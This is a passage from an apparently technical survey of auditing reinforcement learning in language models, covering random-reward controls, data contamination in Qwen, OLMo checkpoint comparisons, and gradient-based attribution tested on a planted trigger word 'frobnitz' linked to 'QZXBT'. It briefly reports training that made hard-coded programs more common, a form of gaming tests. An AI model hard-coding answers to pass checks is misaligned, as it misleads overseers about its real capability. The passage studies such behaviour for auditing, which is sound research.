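*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains mainly to data contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model's rate fell to zero on a newer benchmark.

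They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought it back to the score the untrained model gets without the chat template (the standard formatting around a prompt). *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that such training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

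Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains on synthetic problems. The paper compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after it began training on more specialised data. Both learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination of model and outputs. On the earlier checkpoint's outputs, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On the later checkpoint's outputs, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

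The difference therefore lies in the model being updated. The same outputs with the same rewards can strengthen a useful skill in one network and do almost nothing in another, presumably because the two networks share parameters between outputs in different ways. Training sometimes worked even without real questions. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no evaluation exceeded 23 per cent.

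Gupta and Joshi call the dispute unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. An audit can be done without resolving it, because the control shows which behaviours become more common without a meaningful reward, whichever mechanism is responsible.

A random-reward control has to be run more than once. In one set of eight runs by Mao and colleagues, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, but four runs produced nearly all of the gain. A single run could have suggested either that random rewards raise accuracy or that they don't. Across twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

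### What the control misses

Some distortions appear only when the reward depends on the output. In the earlier example, hard-coding became more common because penalties had only half their proper effect. In a control with random rewards, half of all outputs of every kind receive the weakened penalty, so the average weight is +0.125 for both honest and hard-coded programs. With exact gradients, a constant like this cancels out, so the control would not show the increase in hard-coding.

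Subtracting the control's result from the real one can also overstate the checker's contribution. Gao adds a third run, which rewards the most common answer in the group. In the simulator, when the most common answer was right 80 per cent of the time, correct rewards beat random ones by 12.2 points, and rewarding the majority achieved 11.6 of those points without a checker. When the most common answer was right only 35 per cent of the time, majority rewards did harm and the whole gain came from the checker. The third run is a sensible addition, but the exact shares shouldn't be applied to real models, because random rewards do nothing in the simulator.

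None of these experiments used a diffusion language model. A developer could run the random-reward control on one, once for each surrogate. If a behaviour grew consistently under the mean-field estimate but not when training scored the recorded path, the surrogate would be the likely cause.

### Tracing a behaviour to particular outputs

Data attribution tries to go further and identify the training outputs that caused a behaviour. The usual methods count a training output as a cause if its gradient points the same way as the gradient that would make the behaviour more likely. This is the overlap $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ introduced at the start, here computed between a past output and a present behaviour.

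*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested such methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Ten supervised examples taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to link the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the answer "QZXBT". GRPO then strengthened the link by giving a bonus to some of the outputs that contained "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. A good method should find the outputs that received the bonus.

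Nautiyal had confirmed the cause by retraining in a closely matched earlier setup. Removing the bonus outputs lowered the share of test prompts on which the behaviour appeared by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other outputs made no difference in any run.

The gradient methods picked out the bonus outputs with a precision of about 0.4, compared with 0.09 for chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did as well or better in two of the three runs. GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, and the bonus created such groups, so the methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something. Among the early steps with a non-zero gradient, every method did about as well as chance.

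Nautiyal then compared individual outputs within a group, using newly generated ones because the training logs hadn't kept the text. Outputs containing "QZXBT" were also the most fluent under the trained model, so a simple measure of fluency identified them at least as well as the gradients did. The table shows the results after correcting for fluency. Each figure is the probability that the method ranks an output with the behaviour above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

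| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

On a new set of outputs from the second model, its result for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The behaviour also varied across three training runs with identical settings, appearing in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts.

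In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" token alone matched a target built from places where the model had written the token itself, but not a target built by inserting it at the start of a reply. Attribution may therefore work better on the few tokens that express a behaviour than on whole outputs. However, Nautiyal tested only one nonsense word, and a habit such as flattery has no single corresponding token.

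Other work uses attribution to choose training data. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies it in PPO to filter out outputs that reach a correct answer through spurious reasoning. But a filter can be useful even if it doesn't identify causes correctly. In Nautiyal's experiment, even ranking steps by gradient size would have picked out many of the ones that mattered.

### Attribution with an approximate likelihood

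Nautiyal's model was autoregressive, so the software could compute its log-probabilities directly. For a diffusion model, attribution has to use the surrogate's gradient on the training side, because that is the gradient the update applied. On the behaviour's side, it should use the true gradient. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the behaviour's log-probability is approximately

$$\eta\sum_j w_j\,\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_\theta(y_j\mid x),\ \nabla\log\pi_\theta(\text{behaviour}\mid x)\big\rangle.$$

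If the surrogate is used on both sides, the sum predicts the change in the surrogate. For the earlier ELBO step on "good morning", this shortcut would overstate the effect by 44 per cent. It can also get the direction wrong. The ELBO of "hello there" fell over the updates that made the greeting more common, so attribution based on the ELBO would wrongly list outputs as having suppressed it.

Such a list can still accurately describe the updates the software made, but finding out whether the behaviour became more common requires exact probabilities or fresh samples. The most direct test of a suspected cause is to remove the suspected outputs, retrain with several seeds, and count how often the behaviour appears in new samples, compared with runs that leave out an equal number of other outputs. This multiplies the compute needed for training, so for large models it is realistic only for short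 runs or for behaviours serious enough to justify it.
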